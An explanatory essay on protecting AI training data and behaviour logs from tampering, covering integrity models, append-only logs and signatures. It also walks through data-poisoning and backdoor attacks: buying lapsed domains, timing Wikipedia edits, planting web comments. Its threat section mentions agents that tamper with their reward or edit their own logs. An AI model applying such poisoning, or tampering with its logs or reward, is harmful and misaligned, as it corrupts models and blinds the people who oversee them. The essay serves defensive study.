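# Isolating AI training data and behaviour logs to protect them from tampering

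## What is protected, from whom, and by which three barriers

An AI model learns its behaviour from training data, and people judge the finished system largely by logs of what it did. Anyone who can tamper with these can change the model's behaviour through the data or hide it through the logs. Protecting both is a problem of integrity, which in computer security means that data is what its authorised authors wrote. Three kinds of barrier, all older than modern AI, help protect integrity: limits on who can write, data paths that run one way, and logs that accept additions but no revisions.

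### Training data, behaviour logs and four forms of tampering

Training data means everything a model learns from. For a large language model, most of it is text and images from the web. Developers then add smaller sets for particular tasks, people's ratings of the model's answers, and the tasks and scores used in reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries things and learns to do more of what scores well. An attacker can target any of these. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, classes data poisoning (planting examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves) as an attack on integrity, and notes that it can affect both the general first round of training and later fine-tuning for specific tasks. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that someone could also pollute the ratings by encouraging incorrect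 answers.

A behaviour log records what an AI system received, did and produced, so that others can check the system later. A chatbot's log may contain little more than questions and answers. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. A useful log of an agent also includes every tool call with its parameters and result, because the final output rarely shows which of many steps went wrong.

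People can tamper with training data or behaviour logs in four ways. The first is to alter existing entries. In Google's example, an insider who labels images by hand for an abuse-detection model mislabels some of them, so the model gets worse at recognising certain kinds of abuse. The second is to delete entries, as when an engineer removes from the log the hour in which an agent wiped a customer's database. The third is to insert entries. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recounts how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1's developers used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The fourth is to keep an event from being recorded at all, for instance by running an agent with logging switched off for one of its tools.

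Insertion needs little material. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Spot checks on a web-sized collection are unlikely to find them. Omission is probably the hardest of the four to notice, because an entry that nobody wrote doesn't leave even the gap in the numbering that a deleted entry may leave.

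Training data and logs need opposite permissions. The training job has to read its data but should not be able to change it, and very few people should have write access. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE study for the US Air Force, describes a database of interstate transport routes with similar needs. Many unimportant programs consult it, but military logistics depend on it in an emergency, so everyone should be able to read it and nobody should be able to modify it. A system under observation has to write to its log constantly but must never be able to alter earlier entries, and it may not need to read the log at all. Ordinary file permissions handle this badly because permission to write usually allows overwriting as well as adding.

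### Integrity is not secrecy

Military computing dealt with secrecy first. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) precisely defined "security" and "compromise" in a mathematical model of a computer system. The Bell-LaPadula rules sort programs and files into levels. A program may read files at its own level or below, but may write only to files at its own level or above. Otherwise, a program that had read a secret could copy it into a public file.

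Kenneth Biba, who developed the model in the 1977 MITRE study, saw that the secrecy rules do not prevent sabotage, because they let a program with the lowest clearance write to the most secret file. His strict integrity policy instead ranks programs and data by trustworthiness and reverses both rules.

| | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (strict integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | its own level and below | its own level and above |
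| A program may write | its own level and above | its own level and below |

Each program or piece of data x has an integrity level I(x). A program p may read data d only if I(p) ≤ I(d), and may write to d only if I(d) ≤ I(p). If p copies something from d₁ to d₂, then I(d₂) ≤ I(p) ≤ I(d₁), so information can move only to data of equal or lower integrity, however many times it is copied. The write rule stops direct attacks, and the read rule stops indirect ones, in which a trusted program takes in something bad and then does the damage itself. MITRE's examples were a knife attack for the direct kind and poison hidden in somebody's food for the indirect kind.

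Protecting the integrity of data does not make the data true. Under MITRE's definition, a system has integrity if it sticks to the standard its makers set, whether or not that standard is any good. A dataset full of honest mistakes can have perfect integrity, and so can one that anyone may download.

Training on web data breaks Biba's reading rule by design, because a training run is among the most trusted processes an AI developer operates and anyone can write to the web. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners from three other countries, state in *AI Data Security* (2025) that nobody can simply assume that web-scale datasets are clean or free of malicious content. Developers use them anyway because no trusted source offers nearly as much text.

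The same conflict arises after training, when a model reads web pages or a computer screen on a user's behalf. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) proposes masking the untrusted parts of the screen, because treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) discusses another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, under which a program may read anything, but its integrity level, and that of whatever it produces, drops to the lowest level it has read. Applied to training, this policy would give a finished model the same level as the least trustworthy page in its data, which is logically consistent but of little help to anyone who wants to rely on the model. MITRE had already complained that levels only ever fall under this policy, and that restarting the program is the only way to recover.

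Current practice looks most like a third policy in the 1977 study, which forbids writing upwards, allows reading from anywhere, and leaves each program to check what it reads. For training data, the check is filtering, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call "a best-effort endeavor". So once developers have the data, the rule on writing is the only one they can hope to enforce strictly.

Logs are also hard to fit under that rule, because an agent is a low-trust writer and its log should be a high-trust record. Under strict integrity, the agent could make no entries at all. Biba's model has a single mode, modification, for every kind of change, whereas an append-only log permits adding entries but not revising them. Such a log can establish that an entry arrived at a certain point in the sequence and has not changed since. It can't establish that the entry is accurate, which is a particular concern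 if the agent wrote it.

### The three barriers

The most common barrier is a limit on who can write. It usually relies on logical isolation, meaning separation by software rules such as permissions, firewalls and sandboxes. A checking component compares each request to change a file with a list of who may do what. MITRE set three conditions for such a component: every access passes through it, nobody unauthorised can modify it, and its designers can prove that it enforces the policy. Google advises AI developers to give a training job access only to the data it needs, because code with wider access could poison data without being noticed. The barrier's weak point is the list of permissions, which is itself data that can be changed. On Multics, the operating system MITRE was working with, anyone who could modify a directory could grant themselves access to everything beneath it. Every system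 has privileged operators, meaning people or programs that can change the barrier itself.

A one-way data path restricts the direction in which data can travel, instead of relying on an access list. A data diode does this through physical isolation, meaning separation by hardware. It has only a transmitter at one end of the link and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back whatever the software does. Software can imitate this with a queue that lets a program add messages but not fetch or change them, though anyone who administers the queue can undo the restriction. To protect a log, the path runs from the AI system to the log store, so an intruder on the AI system cannot read what the store holds. A message sent along this path could still, in principle, be an instruction to overwrite old entries, so the receiving software must treat everything that arrives as a new entry.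 One-way systems also need repairs and updates, and the maintenance channel that delivers them is often a path in the forbidden direction.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or remove existing ones. Some use write-once storage, which prevents records from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Others use cryptographic structures such as the Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value changes if any entry beneath it changes. Append-only logs can protect training data as well as behaviour logs. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend recording every change to a dataset in an append-only ledger, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed. They also want each lasting edit, even the cropping of an image, stored as a new entry beside the old one. They concede that developers may have to delete material that is no longer relevant, so somebody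 needs the power to delete. An append-only log alone also cannot stop someone from leaving an entry out.

### Hashes, signatures, and the difference between preventing and detecting

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and with a secure method nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. A dataset's publisher can also publish its hash, and a developer who downloads the dataset can recompute the hash and compare the two. This fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A match also shows only that the data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so the check can't detect poisoned data that was already in the file.

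A digital signature guards against a replaced hash. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The signer's software computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature for exactly this data. An attacker who swaps the file cannot make a valid signature for the new one without stealing the private key. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to sign original datasets, to have each person who revises the data sign the revision, and to verify the database's certificate at each training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

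Permissions, data diodes and write-once storage block changes to data. Hashes and signatures make data tamper-evident, meaning that a change can still happen but a person who checks will see it. The 1977 study considered a policy of this weaker kind for improper modifications and judged it ill-suited to computer systems. Opinion has shifted since, partly because prevention requires a trustworthy party to run the barrier, and there may not be one.

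The value of detection depends on when the check takes place. A developer who finds altered training data before the training run only has to delay the run. If they find it afterwards, the model has already learned from the data, and Google notes that removing a backdoor may require retraining the model from scratch. A failed check on a log proves that somebody interfered with it, but the original entry is lost unless there is a copy the intruder couldn't reach.

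### Who might tamper

Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the main threats. The choice of barrier depends less on an attacker's motive than on the access the attacker starts with.

Outsiders have no authorised access to the data or logs, but they can write to the websites that developers collect from, or steal an employee's password to gain an insider's access. Insiders already have authorised access, and may act out of grievance or ideology, or for a foreign government. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a state intelligence service. Requiring a second person to approve each change helps against an insider acting alone, but less against two working together.

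Suppliers provide datasets, labelling work and pre-trained models. A signature protects their product on the way to the customer, but not against poisoning that happened before the supplier signed it. A compromised model also passes its flaws to the models that developers build on it. If an AI agent causes an accident, the company operating it has a motive to edit the log, and its administrators have legitimate access to the machine. The company can override permissions it sets itself, so an outside party has to hold a copy of the log, or at least of its hashes.

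The remaining threat is the model itself. An agent that can edit files may be able to change its own log, or data that will train its successor, unless someone has stored them out of its reach. Alignment researchers worked on a version of this problem between about 2016 and 2021, mostly in theory. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that the function that scores an agent is typically a program on a nearby computer, so a capable agent may score higher by changing the program or its inputs than by doing the task. Everitt and colleagues did not expect isolation or encryption of the scoring process to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, and they proposed designs that would give the agent no reason to tamper. By 2026 the concern was no longer only theoretical, because of an incident at OpenAI that has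 its own section below.

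## Public training datasets: changes made before the data is stored

The barriers described so far protect data that a developer already holds. Most training data sits on other people's websites first, and whoever controls one of those sites can change the data without breaking into anything. Earlier research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already write to the dataset, and studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, shows how an outsider could get chosen material into particular, widely used datasets. It describes two methods, one for datasets that consist of web addresses and one for periodic copies of a site that the public can edit.

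### Datasets made of web addresses

A dataset for training an image model usually pairs each picture with a caption. LAION-5B, which the non-profit group LAION released in 2022, has five billion pairs, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. Few groups can afford to host that much, and distributing copies of other people's photographs raises privacy and copyright problems. So the maintainers publish an index of each picture's web address and caption instead. Anyone training on the dataset runs a downloader, a program that fetches the pictures from the original websites.

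The files at the addresses listed in an index can change after the index is published, so a developer who fetches an address in 2023 may not get the picture that a maintainer saw there in 2021. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view" poisoning, and they concentrated on the easiest version, buying lapsed domain names. Registrars only lease out domain names, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve new files at the old addresses. The buyer doesn't need to know when the next developer will download the dataset, because every later download will collect the new files. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are stored in the index, which stays the same after publication.

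The study covered ten datasets. In May and August 2022 the researchers looked up every domain name in each of them from two data centres, and counted a name as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired names a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that speculators had already bought. Some of the results:

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
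|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more lapsed domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000 that same day, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it. For LAION-400M, control of 0.01% of the pictures, or about 40,000, would have cost no more than $60 at 2023 prices.

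Carlini and colleagues tested whether such small percentages were enough. They trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures per target (0.00025% of the dataset) and leaving all the captions unchanged. They tried to make the model mislabel a particular picture, which worked for six out of ten targets, and to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, which worked for nine out of ten. The success rates are rough because there were so few targets and only one training run, but they show that an attacker who controls only the pictures can still do harm.

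The attack matters only if people still download these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month, returning "not found" to every request for a picture. Many requests came from ordinary web crawlers, so the researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's files on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. By this strict count, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

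They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M they sampled a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack before late 2022, but the searches could have missed a small one. About 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed in some way by August 2022, less than a year after release, so a few thousand poisoned ones would have been hard to spot.

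### Hashes and their false alarms

The defence against split-view poisoning is to put a hash of each picture in the index, so that the downloader can discard any picture that doesn't match. The maintainer has to compute the hashes when collecting the pictures. If COYO's makers had waited until release day, someone could have bought lapsed domains and replaced the pictures there before they were hashed.

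Hashes detect every change, including harmless ones. Websites often re-encode, resize and crop their pictures, so the hashes no longer match. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have discarded more than 60% of the pictures still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless, to stop an attack that nobody had yet seen in use.

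A perceptual hash gives similar values for pictures that look alike, so it tolerates resizing, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this kind. Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack, and that a defence that avoids losing a lot of data would need new ideas.

Hashes also protect a dataset only if software checks them. Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had cryptographic hashes, but neither had an official downloader, so people used third-party scripts. The researchers examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program.

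CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began publishing hashes of their images after Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the problem. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the downloader that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check and LAION-400M's hashes are both optional, because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three more datasets of the same type were released in 2023, after the first version of the study was public, and none had hashes.

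Reviewers at a leading security conference objected that the study's attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The reviewers had a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to a developer about to download one of these datasets. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and FBI still named LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable. The LAION dataset had hashes by then, so whether it is vulnerable depends on whether the person downloading it turns on the hash check.

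### Edits timed to enter a snapshot

A maintainer can avoid split views by storing one copy of the data and giving it to everyone. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawlers from copying the live site and publishes complete snapshots instead. It takes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the snapshot.

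An attacker can also time the edit. At the time of the study, the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking most of a day to finish. An outsider could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before that moment ends up in the snapshot, even if someone corrects the article shortly afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning".

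They estimated the danger from public records, without making any edits. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Allowing for errors in the predicted times, they calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot if someone tried once on every article. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison. The median across languages was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Nobody could edit every article in practice, since Wikipedia limits the rate of editing and blocks abusive accounts, but someone interested in only a few articles could try repeatedly and would do better than these figures suggest.

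Freezing a dataset also preserves whatever someone has planted in it. On the live site, a moderator can repair a vandalised article in five minutes, but the snapshot keeps the vandalised version for good, and every developer who uses that snapshot trains on it. Write-once storage or a signed hash would protect the bad version just as it would a good one. Review therefore has to come before the freeze, and both of the defences that the researchers proposed are meant to allow time for it.

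The first defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who can't predict when an article will be copied has to keep a malicious edit in place for the whole snapshot. With an average review time of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The second and more thorough defence is to hold the copy for a while before publishing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, moderators catch about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share that remains from about half to 10%. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text.

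Neither defence helps against an edit that no moderator notices. Attackers could choose articles with little activity or languages with few volunteers, or make changes that look fine to human readers and affect only the model. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Two years later, guidance from the NSA, CISA and FBI still described the snapshots as taken at known times and recommended both defences.

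### Text from the whole web

Wikipedia matters less to language models than it used to. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. Common Crawl, an archive of pages copied from across the web, supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents and all of two other well-known text datasets, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

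Neither of the defences above works for Common Crawl, because it has no earlier, trusted version of each page to compare hashes with and no moderators to review pages during a delay. But an attacker can't be sure which pages the archive will include, and developers filter the text heavily before training. It was unclear whether planted text would get past both obstacles until Graf and colleagues tried to measure it.

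They looked at public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to a page that belongs to someone else. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped planted text for existing comments in stored copies of pages, then ran the copies through the tools that developers use. The planted text had to get past three stages. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of what was left. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is the product of these:

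0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. It is probably somewhat too high, because the first figure counts every page with comments, and some sites don't let people post without an account. The same method showed that online advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, don't work for an attacker, because their content doesn't appear in the plain text extracted from the crawler's output.

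Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed cruder poison, such as strings of nonsense, but about two thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. Text that reads naturally is harder to filter out at every stage, and propagandists would write that kind of text anyway.

### How much poison is enough

A success rate of 0.13% can matter because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents. For years researchers described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger datasets are harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as datasets grow. The figure of 250 documents mentioned earlier comes from this paper.

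Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Larger models got more text, at roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

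The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the data so that it would comply when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This seems to conflict with advice that NSA, CISA and FBI had published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The advice has some support, since Souly and colleagues also found that a long stretch of purely clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But mixing in more clean data from the start seems to help very little.

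If 250 documents are enough and 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and the 250 documents only made models produce gibberish. Those models had also not gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into a product, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive it.

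Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested it for a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the web text used to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, aiming to make them run a command of the attacker's choice when they met a trigger. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this second phase when 0.1% of the original training text, or about half a million documents, was poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not have alerted a developer to the backdoor.

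The attack still worked on 1.4% of prompts with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger. That result comes from a single training run, but together with Souly and colleagues' experiment, it suggests that the amount of poisoned data needed depends a good deal on what the attacker wants the model to do, and that gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to train into a model.

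The evidence is less clear on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest with the file-path trigger. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while a model eleven times larger kept less than 15%. The two teams measured different things, so both results could hold. The models in these studies had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

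### Unchanged data can still be harmful

A hash reveals only changes made after somebody computed it. If someone buys a lapsed domain after the maintainer has hashed its pictures, any replacement files won't match and the downloader will reject them. But if someone edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot, or leaves a comment on a page before Common Crawl copies it, the hash of the stored file will match because the poison was already in it. No integrity check can detect this kind of poisoning, since the data hasn't changed since it was collected.

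A developer has to judge the content to catch this kind of poison, and two results from late 2026 show how hard that is. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers had the company's Claude model write training data that would pass a safety monitor similar to those used in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting examples, so a dataset that looks harmless when tested alone may become harmful when mixed with other data.

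### What the 2025 guidance asks for

In their guidance, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend most of Carlini and colleagues' defences, along with signatures and record-keeping. For datasets made of web addresses, they recommend that curators attach a hash to every item and that developers discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also recommend that curators download their own datasets from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed. These downloads could reduce false alarms a little, because a curator who finds that a site has only resized its pictures could approve the new versions, but someone would have to do this for millions of pictures.

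The agencies advise developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. Their advice is most limited for web crawls. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, an idea that Carlini and colleagues had also raised. This would force an attacker to poison many sites, but it would also discard anything that appears on only one. For text, that would exclude most of what makes the web worth collecting. The agencies advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use web crawls until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

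The agencies' advice to sign original datasets and every revision also applies to fine-tuning data and human ratings. A developer should sign each dataset when ingesting it too, and all these signatures should use methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break. The provenance record, the append-only ledger described earlier, should show where each item came from and what path it took through the system. If poisoned data turns up later, the developer can use this record to trace its source and find what else came from there.

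Signatures would stop an intruder from replacing an index and its hashes together, but a dishonest maintainer could still sign different lists for different users. Carlini and colleagues suggested countering this with a public log modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system for website certificates described below.

Current practice falls well short of this. The maintainers who responded to Carlini and colleagues published hashes, and people who download the data often don't check even these. A complete chain of signatures isn't really possible for web text, because people who write web pages don't sign them for AI developers.

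For finished models, the agencies rely on certification more than on signatures. They advise organisations that build on another company's model to ask for a formal statement that its training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier who never looked for a backdoor can give this statement in good faith, because it covers only known material. The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal duty for high-risk systems. All of these checks apply to data before it reaches the developer, so they would not have stopped the intern at ByteDance who already had access to the training run.

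## ByteDance, 2024: a training run altered by someone with access

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. He worked in its commercial technology team and already had access to the computers involved. That November, the company told staff in an internal notice that he had tampered with code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*). ByteDance says the interference took place in June and July. It sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode.

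### Rumours, the ruling and three versions of events

Much larger figures circulated before the lawsuit. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes messages from WeChat groups on 18 October 2024, which alleged that hacked code had reached more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both figures "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported this denial, but its headline still gave $10 million of damage as fact. The 8 million yuan that ByteDance claimed is probably a better estimate of the damage, since a company suing for damages has little reason to ask for less than it lost. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched direct losses such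 as wasted computing power.

The court awarded far less. Bloomberg reviewed the ruling, and 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report, states that the intern, Tian Keyu, was ordered to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and lost all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the wages may be part of that sum. He also says the court rejected the company's other claims, including its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

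Tian repeatedly denied any wrongdoing in 2024. In a podcast in October 2026, he admitted stopping another intern's program but rejected the word "poisoning". Within a day, a long statement appeared online in which former colleagues accused him of much more. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, compares these accounts with ByteDance's notice:

| | ByteDance (2024) | Tian (2026) | Former colleagues (2026) |
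|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July | about five times in ten days | March to July |
| Affected | a research project | one intern's program | two projects, one for images and one for video |
| Method | writing and altering code | a program that stalled or stopped jobs | changes to shared training software and a model component |
| Motive | dissatisfaction with resources | another intern was taking colleagues' computing time | his own project was short of computing power |

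The statement names five people who vouch for it, but no court has ruled on its allegations. According to the statement, the team spent months hunting for what looked like random faults, while Tian attended the meetings and adjusted his code in response to what his colleagues were checking. On 30 July 2024, someone noticed altered data-loading code on one machine, and the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, a colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder.

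### Who should be able to change what

Even by Tian's own account, an intern could halt a colleague's training job. He also says the other intern had administrator rights and was using them to stop people's programs. The principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires, would rule out both. Researchers need to start and stop their own jobs, and disputes over computing time can be settled with software that enforces a quota for each project.

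Access also has to be revoked when a task no longer requires it. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes a separate case at another company in Beijing. The company moved a department's data to a new computing cluster and told staff they could no longer use the old one. Everyone acknowledged the notice, but nobody had disabled their logins. In September 2024 an engineer named Wang logged in to the old cluster and ran a command to delete everything in another department's folder. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it, and affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

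Most computers let a file's owner decide who else may read or change it, which is called discretionary access control. It suits research groups, where people constantly share work, but one careless owner can open a dataset to everyone. Under mandatory access control, the system applies rules that no user can override, not even the file's owner. Bell-LaPadula and Biba are mandatory policies. On an ordinary Linux machine, an administrator can bypass file permissions, so they offer little protection if many people have administrator rights. The former colleagues allege that Tian's scripts used such rights to replace installed software.

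A read-only dataset snapshot applies a mandatory rule to training data. Once the data team releases a numbered version, the storage system blocks any changes to it. Corrections go into a new version, and each training job records which version it used. If ordinary users can't delete a snapshot either, a command like Wang's fails. Someone still has to be able to remove old snapshots, but that person doesn't have to be anyone who trains models.

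### Unchanged data, altered code

A read-only snapshot would not have prevented the most instructive change that Tian's former colleagues describe. A large training run divides the data among many processes that work in parallel. Before each pass through the data, every process shuffles the list of examples using the same seed, a number that determines the order. This gives them all the same order, so each can take a different share. According to the statement, someone altered the code to take the seed from the clock, so each process produced a different order.

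Suppose there are N processes, and each takes 1/N of the examples from its own shuffled list. The chance that a particular process misses a given example is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37 for large N.

In each pass, the model would miss about 37% of its training data and see many other examples more than once. Every file in storage would still match its hash. This change alone might do little lasting damage, because the missed examples are random and differ from pass to pass. But nobody could repeat a run exactly, which would make any other fault much harder to trace. Code in the same place could also skip chosen examples or change their labels in memory without changing any stored file.

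虎嗅网's *田柯宇回应字节训练攻击风波* (2026) recounts the statement's further allegation that altered code doubled the size of a quantity used to update the model while writing normal values to the training log. If so, append-only storage would merely have preserved the false values.

So write restrictions have to cover everything that handles the data on its way into the model: the loading code, the software libraries beneath it, the settings for the run and, in reinforcement learning, the program that computes the scores. Code review helps with some of this, because a second person reads each proposed change before it enters the shared code, and the system refuses unreviewed changes. But the former colleagues allege direct changes to the installed copies of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. A reviewer who reads only the team's own code would not see those changes.

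A stricter arrangement is to build the whole software environment from reviewed code, sign it, and have each machine verify the signature before a job starts. The person running the job then can't alter that environment. Researchers can still experiment in private copies, as long as those copies can't affect anyone else's run. Whoever administers the build system and the signing key could still tamper with the environment.

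### Two people instead of one

Separation of duties limits what such an administrator can do alone. It divides a sensitive operation among different people, so that whoever proposes a change cannot also approve it. The idea comes from accounting, where the employee who requests a payment should not also authorise it. Two-person approval is the simplest version. For a training dataset, one engineer might prepare a new version and another approve it, while a third person, who cannot change the data, reviews the records.

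Take a company with 20 administrators, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by a stolen password, a bribe or a grudge. If any one of them can alter the training data alone, an attacker needs only one:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%.

If every change needs two administrators, the attacker needs at least two, so the chance that exactly one is compromised comes off the total:

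P(at least two) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%.

The second signature cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven. Having fewer administrators also helps, and helps more when two must agree. With five administrators, the chance that at least one is compromised is 4.9%, and the chance that at least two are is 0.1%.

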